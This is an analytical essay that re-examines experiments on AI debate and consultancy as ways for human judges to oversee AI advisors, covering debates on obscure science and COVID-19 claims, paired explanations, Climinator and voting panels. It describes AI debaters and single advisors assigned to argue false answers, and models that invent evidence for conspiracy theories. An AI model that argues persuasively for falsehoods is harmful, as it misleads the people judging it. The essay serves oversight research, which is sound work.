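Carro and colleagues chose ten developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, exoplanets and lab-grown models of embryos, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One statement in each pair is true, and the other is false but similar in length and detail. In one pair, the supercomputer Frontier is described as either the first public exascale computer, which is true, or the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower.

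The participants were Prolific users whose first language was English. Each chose between two general statements about a topic, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate of at most 600 words or questioned an advisor over three rounds, and chose between the specific statements again. The researchers told them not to look anything up and excluded people who rushed or failed an attention check. This left 507 of about 690 people across five conditions. In two of these conditions, participants then discussed the debate with other people or with AI models.

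People hold their strongest beliefs about politically divisive topics, but many of these topics have no agreed answer against which to score a judge. Rahman and colleagues kept a divisive topic and used only its verifiable claims. Carro and colleagues instead chose obscure topics, looking for clear answers and weak beliefs. They thought that debate might be even more effective there, because people are more prone to confirmation bias on familiar topics.

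Few people are attached to their beliefs about Frontier, so a gain on obscure topics is good evidence that debate can inform people, but weak evidence that it can change beliefs they want to keep.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The earlier experiments they review fit this view. Short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see.

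The researchers' own data offer weak evidence of the same thing. Judges who were less confident before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than confident ones, depending on the cutoff between the two groups. This difference could easily be chance (all p-values were above .15). If it is real, debate should help less with contested claims, because fewer judges start out unsure.

The rules of these debates also made the false side unusually hard to defend. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from a general stance, so the debater with the false statement had to defend a false picture of the whole topic. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and argued that a country cannot ban something that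 doesn't exist. People who make false claims about vaccines or the climate seldom have to deny anything so easy to check, because they can quote a real study and leave out the rest. Even with this advantage for the honest side, 39 of the 92 debate judges finished with the wrong answer.

### How much can a start below chance prove?

The table gives the results for everyone who answered alone before and after a debate or a consultancy. It includes people who later discussed their debate with others, because they gave their second answer alone before that discussion. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report, and the row for all debates is the sum of the three groups above it.

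| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |
| All debates | 324 | 157 (48.5%) | 190 (58.6%) | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

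The published claim that debate improves accuracy is based on the result in the first row. McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their answers, gives p = .028, corrected for the number of tests in the paper. But this group started below 50%, and a group that starts low by chance tends to do better the second time even if it learns nothing.

Bad luck plausibly explains at least part of the low start. If all 92 judges had been guessing, their score would have been this far from 50% about one time in eight. The other two debate groups answered questions from the same set and started at 52.0% and 50.5%. The questions may also have misled judges, since Carro and colleagues deliberately made the false statements plausible and about half the judges held the false general belief.

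No expert checked the statements, so some judges may have lost points unfairly. For example, the researchers count as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Scientists have printed tissues and small organ-like structures, but a well-informed person could reasonably say that nobody has yet printed a working human organ.

If the 23 judges who changed their answers had been guessing both times, 13 or 14 of them would have switched to the right answer by chance, because more judges had started out wrong than right. In fact 19 did, and chance would produce a result at least that good only about once in 70 tries. A rebound from a bad start therefore explains some of the 16-point gain, but probably not all of it.

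Final accuracy is less impressive than the gain. With 53 right answers out of 92, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so we cannot conclude from this group alone that people who read a debate do better than chance.

Pooling all 324 debate judges gives a better estimate. Their accuracy rose by 10.2 points to 58.6% (interval about 53% to 64%), with 58 judges switching to the correct answer and 25 switching away from it. This is strong evidence that the debates helped, though the published gain is the largest of the three and the smallest is only 3.8 points.

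An overseer who is right 59% of the time is still not much use. According to Carro and colleagues, language models that answered the same questions without a debate or an assigned belief were right about 80% of the time, so people would have done better by asking one of them.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. In a pool of judges from the debate and discussion conditions, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right. Among answers with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of answers met that threshold. A developer could use only the confident judgments, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of the answers.

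### Was debate better than consultancy?

Carro and colleagues planned tests between conditions, but they don't report one comparing debate with consultancy for human judges. A rough comparison using the counts in the table gives a final accuracy of 53 of 92 after debates and 39 of 80 after consultancies, a gap of 8.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 24 points, and if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

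Using all 324 debate judges widens the gap slightly, to 9.9 points, but the interval still includes zero (about −2 to 22). The consultancy group has only 80 people, which limits the precision of the estimate. An experiment would need nearly 500 judges in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap.

Debate compares more favorably on changes in accuracy than on final accuracy. The 92 debate judges gained 16.3 points and the consultancy judges lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval of about 2 to 36. But the debate judges started low, and this comparison counts their entire recovery as a benefit of debate. With all 324 debate judges, the difference falls to 12.7 points and the interval again includes zero.

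The comparison between debate and consultancy also calls for caution because Carro and colleagues ran them as separate experiments with different average pay, £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which may have attracted different people. The share of judges who held the true general belief was 60% in consultancy and 51% in debate. The consultancy judges could also ask questions, whereas the debate judges only read a transcript. If asking questions helps, the comparison understates the benefit of debate.

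Rahman and colleagues found a gap of 10.1 points on COVID-19 claims, so the two estimates agree closely. The second adds some support but couldn't establish the advantage by itself.

The two experiments also had similar results for confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 among the consultancy judges, whose accuracy slipped, and from 58 to 68 among the 92 debate judges, whose accuracy rose. More judges switched their answer with a single advisor (43%) than in the debates (25%), but about as many of the single-advisor switches were harmful as beneficial.

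### Does the benefit carry over to related claims?

If a debate corrects a judge's understanding of a topic, the judge should also do better on related claims outside the debate. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone might read the debate about American policy on supersonic airliners and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

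Before the debate, 50.56% of these judges were right about the first claim. Afterwards, 58.43% were right about the second, which is not significantly above chance (interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take the 58.43% as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is almost identical to the 57.61% of judges who were right about the claim they had read a debate on.

That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −15 to 13.3 points. If nothing had carried over, the judges would have scored about 50% on the second claim. That is roughly 8 points below their score on debated claims, a difference well inside the interval. The second question may also just have been easier. Testing this would have required a group that answered it without reading any debate, and the experiment had none.

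The related claims were also unusually easy to infer from the debated one. A judge who learns that supersonic airliners carried passengers can infer the probable answer to several other questions. COVID-19 claims are less closely connected. Learning that most people who recover make antibodies does little to help a judge decide whether cloth masks block aerosols. A debate might still help with other claims by changing which sources a judge trusts, but this test couldn't detect that.

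### Explanations for and against

A simpler way to show both sides is to have a model write a short case for a claim and another against it, with no replies. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. They recruited 80 people, 16 for each of five conditions, and each person judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia. Half the claims were true, and all came from a game whose players wrote them to fool each other.

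Some participants saw only the claim, and others saw ten Wikipedia passages. A third group read a single explanation in which the model gave its own answer, which was right for 78% of the claims in the full set. A fourth read one explanation arguing that the claim was true beside another arguing that it was false. (The fifth group saw both the passages and the single explanation, and did no better than people who had only the passages.)

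The table gives the share of right answers, depending on whether the model's single explanation for that claim was right or wrong.

| What participants saw | Claims the single explanation got right | Claims the single explanation got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| A single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

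A wrong explanation pushed people's accuracy well below chance, and adding an opposing explanation brought it back to about what it would have been with the passages. But the second explanation also removed much of the benefit of a right one, because people had to work out which to believe. Overall accuracy was 74% with a single explanation, 73% with the passages, and about 69% with paired explanations, the last figure inferred from the table rows.

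The trade-off is the same as between consultancy and debate, and the break-even point can be calculated the same way. If the single explanation is right in a share p of cases, its readers will be right 35% + 52% × p of the time, and readers of the pair 56% + 17% × p. These are equal when p is 0.60. The estimate is very rough, because the claims the model got wrong were also harder for people with no help. But like the 70% figure for COVID-19 debates, it suggests that two-sided formats are worth using only when the single advisor is fairly unreliable.

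Participants' comments suggest that the pairs of explanations worked partly because GPT-3.5 was bad at arguing for false answers. In about 27% of the reasons people gave, they accepted an answer because both explanations ended up supporting it. For example, the model's case for a false claim about the only surviving sled from the film *Citizen Kane* included the fact that there had been more than one sled. A newer model would probably not make this mistake. The models that Costello and colleagues allowed to invent evidence were mostly very effective at arguing for conspiracy theories.

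When the false explanation was competent, people had no way to test it. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The explanation in favor repeated this, and the one against correctly put him fifth. Readers could see that the explanations disagreed but not which was false. In a debate, the honest side could at least name the managers above him, and the dishonest side would have to invent an answer.

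The group that read passages without AI, a comparison missing from Rahman and colleagues' experiment, took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the single explanation. For these claims, the AI's explanation saved time but didn't make people noticeably more accurate.

These claims were about moons and baseball, so few participants had any stake in the answers. Some said they knew nothing about the topic and would just trust ChatGPT. People with strong views on vaccines are unlikely to react that way.

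### Debates among several personas

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, studied topics on which people have strong views, such as whether abortion bans should be illegal, and lighter ones such as space colonization. They built a system in which a language model plays several characters with different perspectives, who debate a question the user chooses. Each participant reported their attitudes to eight topics, then used both this system and an ordinary search system. The researchers tracked eye movements to see how much attention participants gave to views they disagreed with.

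In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Shi and colleagues reported that the debates reduced confirmation bias and left people less convinced of their initial beliefs than the search system did. In the September 2025 version, after reanalysing their data, they no longer found a significant gain in attention to opposing views or in belief change. They did find a "buffering effect", in which the debates seem to reduce bias among people with a strong general tendency towards it. This is a subgroup result from a reanalysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

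Eye movements are also hard to interpret, because someone who spends longer on an opposing argument may be considering it seriously or looking for faults in it. The students in Taber and Lodge's study spent extra time on opposing arguments and mostly attacked them, so judging open-mindedness by time spent could make the most biased readers look the most open-minded.

More importantly, the questions had no answer key. Whether a person should become less convinced of a view on abortion after reading a debate depends on the arguments and the person's values. So even the original result would have shown only that the debates changed how people read, which may not improve their judgment.

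### A contrarian in climate fact-checking

*Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate* describes Climinator, a tool that fact-checks climate claims through debate without a human judge. Several language models, called Advocates, each assess a claim. Some may draw only on particular documents, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, while one is a general model without that restriction. A separate model, the Mediator, collects their verdicts and reasons. If the Advocates disagree, it asks for further discussion before giving a final verdict.

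The developers also added an Advocate that imitates climate change denial, for instance by questioning how much humans contribute to greenhouse gas emissions. They wanted to make sure the system could cope with adversarial arguments, since misinformation is often subtle.

Unlike the debates in the experiments, this design doesn't give the two sides equal standing. The contrarian is one voice among several, and the others rely on authoritative sources. This avoids false balance, but it also means the choice of sources determines much of the answer, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the arguments themselves favored the truth. If the IPCC were mistaken on a question, most of the Advocates would repeat the mistake.

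*Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) tested Climinator on claims from two fact-checking websites, Climate Feedback and Skeptical Science, and reported high accuracy. The later journal article is *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025). Climinator's developers also say it did better than general models such as GPT-4o on detailed climate claims. These tests measure whether the system gives the right verdict, not whether a person who doubts climate science would believe it.

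Climinator is a single advisor to its users, because they receive one verdict from the Mediator. The debate inside the system may make that advisor more reliable, and so more likely to pass the break-even point. But its verdict would be least persuasive to people who distrust the IPCC, who are also the most likely to need it. Showing them the Advocates' arguments might help, especially if the contrarian Advocate raised the doubts they have and another Advocate answered them.

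## Does it matter which side the judge starts on?

Mainstream and skeptical judges gained almost the same accuracy from the COVID-19 debates, about 7 percentage points. The groups differed only after consultancy, when mainstream judges became less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance. Judges' confidence in their first answer, and whether their general belief makes the wrong answer look natural, seem to matter more than their starting side.

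### Mainstream and skeptical judges

The table shows Rahman and colleagues' results for the two groups.

| | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debate | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy after debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy before consultancy | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 55.9% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues summarize this as an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for skeptical ones. These figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, so they don't show that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much. About half of the mainstream judges' gap comes from the 7.5 points they lost in consultancy. Skeptical judges gained 5 points in consultancy, and more than half of their 4.7-point gap existed before the sessions started.

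The NeurIPS version adds human judges on climate claims. In its abstract, Rahman and colleagues report that the largest advantage for mainstream judges was 15.2 points, on COVID-19, so their advantage on climate claims was presumably smaller.

The evidence that skeptical judges do better with debate than with consultancy is weak. Rahman and colleagues give p < 0.01 for the 4.7-point gap in a figure caption, but p = 0.2 in the text, where they call it not significant. The value in the text must be closer to the truth, because skeptical judges gave 149 right answers out of 216 with debate and 142 out of 221 with consultancy. Even if all sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −4 to 14 points. The caption's value is probably a mistake, since the caption gives p < 0.01 for every comparison, including the overall fall of 1.3 points after consultancy.

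Judges' general beliefs hardly predicted their errors on these claims. The two groups started out about equally accurate, and a gap at least as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in three.

The comparison therefore shows that debate worked on people with skeptical views, but not that it worked on people whose skepticism had led them to a wrong answer. The experiment didn't single out this second group, the judges one would worry about most.

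### Following a right or a wrong advisor

The consultancy results make more sense when split by whether the advisor was right. The counts combine the sessions in which the advisor agreed with the judge's first answer and those in which the advisor disagreed.

| Judges who finished with the right answer | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor right | 86% (93 of 108) | 82% (90 of 110) |
| Advisor wrong | 29% (34 of 119) | 47% (52 of 111) |
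| Advisor wrong, judge started right | 39% (30 of 76) | 61% (39 of 64) |
| Advisor wrong, judge started wrong | 9% (4 of 43) | 28% (13 of 47) |

Both groups did well with an advisor who was right. With one who was wrong, mainstream judges did far worse than skeptical judges, and most mainstream judges who had started with the right answer gave it up. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. For skeptical judges, the figures were about 15% and 11%.

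Skeptical judges were better than mainstream judges at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 82% of the advisor's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, a difference of 29 points, while mainstream judges accepted 86% and 71%, a difference of 15 points. Mainstream judges also finished on the advisor's side more often, in 78% of sessions compared with 67% for skeptical judges. But greater trust alone can't explain the gap in accuracy, because when the advisor is right half the time, accepting its answer more often should help about as much as it harms.

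It is unclear why the skeptical judges were better. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts are used to questioning confident statements that cite sources, or perhaps these 34 judges happened to be more careful people. The difference could also be due to chance, since a gap like the one between 15 and 29 points would arise about one time in twelve even if the groups were equally good at this and all sessions were independent.

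Mainstream judges gained no more from debates than skeptical judges did, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate might particularly benefit people with mainstream views by exposing them to competing evidence they may rarely meet elsewhere. Mainstream judges did lose more than skeptical judges when they had only one advisor and it was wrong.

If the pattern is real, the break-even point calculated earlier, about 70%, depends on which side the judge starts on. To do as well as they did after debates, mainstream judges would need an advisor that is right about 74% of the time, and skeptical judges one that is right about 63% of the time. These estimates are very rough because there are so few sessions in each cell.

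### What the regressions show

Some judges are better than others, and each judge contributed several sessions. To allow for this, Rahman and colleagues fitted mixed-effects logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a right answer depend on several things at once. For consultancy, the model was

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × belief + β₂ × experience with language models + β₃ × politics + u

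where p is the probability that the judge answers correctly, and u is a separate adjustment for each judge, higher for those who are generally more accurate. The coefficient β₁ captures the difference between mainstream and skeptical judges, and is easier to read as an odds ratio. A ratio below 1 means that mainstream judges did worse.

In consultancy, the odds ratio was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.10 (p = .11). The skeptical judges' final accuracy was 64.3%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.70 gives 1.26 to 1, or 56%, almost exactly the mainstream judges' accuracy. In debate, the odds ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.71 (p = .66).

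Only the consultancy model includes the judge's political stance (conservative, liberal or moderate). The debate model instead includes whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, because a stepwise procedure, which adds and drops variables according to how well the model fits, selected that variable. The two numbers are hard to compare because the 0.70 compares mainstream and skeptical judges with the same politics, while the 1.10 compares those who live in the same kind of place. Stepwise selection also tends to make results look more certain than they are, because it uses the same data to choose the model and test it.

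Controlling for politics also has a drawback. If most of the skeptical judges were conservative and most of the mainstream ones liberal, the model would have few judges with which to separate the effect of belief from that of politics. Rahman and colleagues don't report accuracy for liberals and conservatives separately, so we can't tell from the experiment whether debate works better for one group than the other.

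A third model combined both formats, left out politics and place of residence, and tested whether the effect of belief differed between debate and consultancy. Its interaction term was 1.55, close to the ratio of 1.10 to 0.70, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74 and p = .13. In the heading for this discussion, Rahman and colleagues state that debate equalizes performance across belief groups while consultancy favors skeptical views, but in the text they say only that debate "may" equalize it.

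The heading goes too far. If belief made the same difference in both formats, an interaction at least this large would turn up about one time in eight. The difference between the groups in consultancy isn't established either, since its interval includes 1. A high p-value for debate isn't evidence that the groups were equal. If skeptical judges are right 69% of the time after a debate, the interval is consistent with mainstream judges being right about 61% to 79% of the time. An experiment would need roughly three times as many sessions to have a good chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

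The regressions may also understate the evidence, because they leave out whether the advisor was right, which had by far the largest effect on the outcome in consultancy. A more direct test would model whether judges' beliefs change how they respond to a wrong advisor. That idea came from these results, so the test would need new data.

### How sure the judge was

General belief is only one way a judge can start on a side. Rahman and colleagues also grouped sessions by the judge's confidence in their first answer to the specific claim, as low (0 to 40), moderate (40 to 70) or strong (70 to 100). For each group, they report final accuracy and the shares of initially right and initially wrong answers that changed. These figures are enough to calculate the number of sessions in each group and the accuracy before the session, and the totals match the overall results.

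| Confidence in first answer | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Wrong first answers corrected (debate, consultancy) | Right first answers lost (debate, consultancy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57% → 77% (60 sessions) | 49% → 56% (55 sessions) | 62%, 54% | 12%, 41% |
| Moderate | 56% → 67% (159 sessions) | 55% → 56% (158 sessions) | 50%, 46% | 20%, 36% |
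| Strong | 70% → 71% (229 sessions) | 69% → 63% (235 sessions) | 33%, 42% | 13%, 27% |

Debates added a net 31 right answers, 29 of them in sessions where the judge started with low or moderate confidence. Debate had almost no effect on accuracy among judges who started out strongly confident, since 23 switched to the right answer and 21 switched away from it.

This is probably the most important result in the experiment for anyone interested in strong beliefs, and it is easy to miss, because Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate beat consultancy at every level of confidence. That is true, but among strongly confident judges the 7-point gap comes almost entirely from consultancy making them worse. (They report p < 0.01 for this gap while describing it as only approaching significance. The counts give a p-value of about .09, so this looks like another slip.)

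A judge can stick with a wrong answer without being stubborn. A judge who is 85% sure of a wrong answer puts the odds at nearly 6 to 1 in its favor. By Bayes' rule, to bring that judge to even odds, the arguments for the other side must be about six times as likely if that side is right as if it is wrong. Three rounds of short arguments may seldom be that strong.

Less confident judges also gained more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but the difference was only about 4 points and could be chance. The judges had little reason to feel strongly about supercomputers, so a smaller difference isn't surprising.

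### Judges with a false general belief

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a judge's general belief predicted error. Judges' general and specific answers matched 67% of the time before any AI input, so an erroneous judge (one with the false general belief) usually started with the wrong specific answer too. The table pools the same three debate groups as before.

| | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges |
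|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 181 | 143 |
| Right before the debate | 65% | 28% |
| Right after the debate | 70% | 44% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 38% (24 of 64) | 33% (34 of 103) |
| Right first answers lost | 12% (14 of 117) | 28% (11 of 40) |

Erroneous judges gained 16 points and grounded judges less than 6, and Carro and colleagues say debate helped erroneous judges considerably more. They also note that none of the changes within a group is significant after correction for multiple tests, and that judges who start lower have more room to improve. The last two rows of the table show that a debate was about as likely to correct a wrong answer from a grounded judge as from an erroneous one. Erroneous judges gained more because more of them had a wrong answer to correct.

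The false general belief still seems to have had some influence, because erroneous judges who started with the right answer were more than twice as likely to abandon it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in thirty, but the difference is based on 11 people, 7 of them from a single group.

Even after a debate, erroneous judges were wrong more often than right. At least some of their improvement from 28% accuracy is probably real. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, the erroneous judges would also have moved towards 50%, but the grounded judges' accuracy would have been lowered towards 50% too, and it rose.

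Consultancy affected the two groups similarly. The number of right answers fell from 29 to 28 among the 48 grounded judges and from 12 to 11 among the 32 erroneous ones. These results don't show the pattern found on COVID-19 claims, where the advisor hurt one group and helped the other, but the groups could easily be too small to reveal it. Both groups became much more confident. The erroneous judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 74, although only about a third of their answers were right. Among erroneous judges who only read a debate, it rose from 61 to 70.

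### Did judges resist unwelcome evidence?

Mainstream and skeptical judges were about 2 points apart in accuracy both before and after the debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the gap between grounded and erroneous judges narrowed from 37 points to 26. If biased assimilation had dominated, judges would have used the debate to defend what they already thought, and these gaps would have widened.

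Changes in confidence show the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues calculated how far each judge's confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. After debates, the average shift was +15.3 for mainstream judges and +14.6 for skeptical ones. After consultancies, the average shifts were −12.6 and +6.9.

Judges did not resist the advisor much in consultancy either. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the advisor "frequently triggers resistance", but when the advisor argued against the judge's first answer, 60% of judges switched to the advisor's side (66% of mainstream judges and 52% of skeptical ones). Only 14% left their first answer when the advisor agreed with it. Being this easily swayed is a different problem from the resistance to changing their minds that students showed in Lord and colleagues' experiment on capital punishment.

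Debate's advantage was about 36 points when the judge started with the right answer and the advisor argued against it, compared with 26 points when the advisor supported the judge's wrong first answer. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggested the opposite, because people should look for flaws in an argument they don't want to accept. But half of the judges who started with the right answer accepted the advisor's argument against it.

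The two experiments don't rule out biased assimilation in debate judges. A judge's first answer to a question about antibodies may be little more than a guess, so the judge may not want it to be true. The researchers also chose thoughtful people and had them explain their decisions, which should encourage accuracy. And biased assimilation, strictly speaking, is about how people rate evidence, which neither experiment asked judges to do. Some judges may well have read the debates one-sidedly, since mainstream judges who stayed wrong finished about 10 points surer of their answer after a debate and 20 points surer after a consultancy.

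Rahman and colleagues' data might allow a better test. GPT-4o matched the claims to survey questions that each judge had answered. One could therefore select the sessions where the judge's survey answer implied the wrong answer to the claim, and see whether debate corrected those judges as often as it corrected judges who had simply guessed wrong.

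## Do several judges do better than one?

A developer usually can't tell in advance which judges hold a false belief, but could give the same debate to several judges and take the majority answer. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into panels of three, 62.5% of the panels voted for the right answer after a debate. Single judges were right only about 4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting didn't reliably make panels of language models more accurate, and they became less accurate when they had to reach agreement.

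### When a majority beats an individual

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With seven such judges, it is right 71% of the time. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei give the general rule, called the Condorcet jury theorem, that adding independent judges makes the majority more accurate if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

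If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of seven 29%. This is a risk with contested claims. Even after a debate, Carro and colleagues' erroneous judges were right only 44% of the time, so a majority of three of them would be right about 41% of the time. Three grounded judges, each right 70% of the time, would reach 78%.

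A developer who recruits judges from the public will get some who hold the false belief and some who don't. With these two accuracies, the average judge is right more than half the time as long as fewer than about three quarters of the public hold the false belief. Above that share, a vote of randomly chosen people is less accurate than one randomly chosen person.

### Shared and opposing beliefs

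Voting also helps less if judges make their mistakes on the same claims, which is likely when they share a belief. Suppose a shared belief points to the right answer on half of all claims and the wrong answer on the other half. Judges who hold it are right 90% of the time on the first half and 30% on the second, so each is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 97.2% of the first half but only 21.6% of the second, for an average of 59.4%, slightly worse than a single judge. Adding more judges who think alike lowers accuracy further.

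Now suppose other people hold the opposite belief, which misleads them on the first half of the claims and helps them on the second. They are also right 60% of the time, but a panel that mixes the two groups does much better.

| Panel (each judge is right 60% of the time) | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| Same belief | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| Opposing beliefs, split 2 to 1 or 4 to 3 | 66.6% | 75.0% |

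The mixed panel even beats judges whose mistakes are unrelated, because each group is likely to be right about the claims the other is likely to get wrong. The developer only needs to know that the two groups tend to make mistakes on different claims, not which group is right about a particular one.

Mainstream and skeptical judges may be wrong about different COVID-19 claims. A claim that sounds critical of masks could mislead mainstream judges, while one that sounds favorable could mislead skeptical judges. An easy first test of whether several judges do better than one would be to group Rahman and colleagues' judges by claim and count their votes, although few of them judged each claim.

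Carro and colleagues' claims are different because the false general belief always favors the wrong answer, so adding judges who hold that belief to a panel of grounded judges can only lower the panel's accuracy. A mixed panel is useful only because nobody knows beforehand which people to leave out.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had already judged a debate alone and sorted them into 72 panels of three. The members of each panel had read the same debate but never met. Carro and colleagues counted each panel's votes from before and after the debate. They also tried weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one very confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones.

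| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 72 panels | 43.1% (31) | 62.5% (45) |
| Confidence-weighted vote, all 72 panels | 45.8% (33) | 65.3% (47) |
| Majority vote, 36 panels with mostly grounded judges | 66.7% (24) | 83.3% (30) |
| Majority vote, 36 panels with mostly erroneous judges | 19.4% (7) | 41.7% (15) |

Both gains of 19.4 points are statistically significant (p = .028), and Carro and colleagues describe voting as the multi-judge method with the largest gains. But these tests compare the same panels before and after a debate, so they show again that debate helps and don't test whether three judges do better than one.

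Panels of judges were right 62.5% of the time. The best available figure for single judges is 58.6%, the accuracy of all 324 people who read a debate. The panels' figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 74%, so the experiment can't establish that panels do better. The difference is about the size theory predicts, since a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would be right 62.8% of the time.

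The same arithmetic explains part of the large gain. Before the debates, single judges were right 48.5% of the time, and when accuracy is below 50%, voting lowers it further. Panels of independent judges would have gone from 47.8% to 62.8%, a gain of 15 points, while their members gained only 10. The panels' low starting point therefore makes voting look more useful than it is. For a developer who wants the right answer, final accuracy matters more than the gain, and using three judges instead of one raises final accuracy by an estimated 4 points.

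Confidence weighting increased the number of correct panels by only two out of 72, and the gain was the same before the debate. Weighting may work less well on contested claims. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who started out strongly confident finished less accurate than those who started with low confidence. If the strongly confident judges were still more confident at the end, weighting would give the less accurate group more influence.

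Debate more than doubled the accuracy of panels in which most judges started out wrong, but those panels were still wrong more often than right. Voting doesn't correct a panel's answer when most of its members remain mistaken.

### Talking it over

Carro and colleagues also had people discuss the debate before answering a third time. In one condition, 127 people met in online chat rooms of two to four, where one of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Before the discussion 80 people were right, and afterward 79 were, with six switching to the right answer and seven switching away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, much as judges become more confident but no more accurate after a consultancy.

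In another condition, 105 people each talked with two language models, one arguing for each answer, without knowing who or what they were talking to. The number of right answers rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose by 5 points.

These results are a little surprising, because Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking helped. In 2018, Navajas and colleagues found that one minute of discussion in small groups improved the groups' combined answers, and in 2019, Becker and colleagues found that social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarized. Much of the research on crowds concerns numerical estimates, where people can compromise and their errors partly cancel. A judge choosing between two statements has no middle position. The people in the chat rooms had also just read three rounds of arguments on both sides, and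 may have had little left to tell each other.

### Panels of language models

For the panels of language models, the researchers instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Every panel included judges with each belief, split 2 to 1 or 4 to 3, and each debate was judged both by panels where most held the true belief and by panels where most held the false one. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters. Others mixed Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the researchers also assigned each judge on these panels random demographic characteristics, such as religion and gender.

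Each model judged the debate alone, then the models discussed it over three rounds. The table gives their accuracy, which is the share of panels that were right in the first row and the share of individual judges who were right in the others.

| Panel | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, which must agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
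| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed models, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed models, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

When copies of the judge voted without discussion, panels of three chose the right answer 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, neither significantly better than the same panels' votes before the debate. Accuracy was close to 50% because the majority's belief nearly determined the vote, and half the panels had a majority instructed to hold the false belief. Panels of three were right 95% of the time when two judges had the true belief, and 12% of the time when two had the false one.

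Discussion made judges conform to the majority whether or not the majority was right, so discussion moved some judges with the false belief towards the truth and some with the true belief away from it. On panels of three copies that were free to disagree, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

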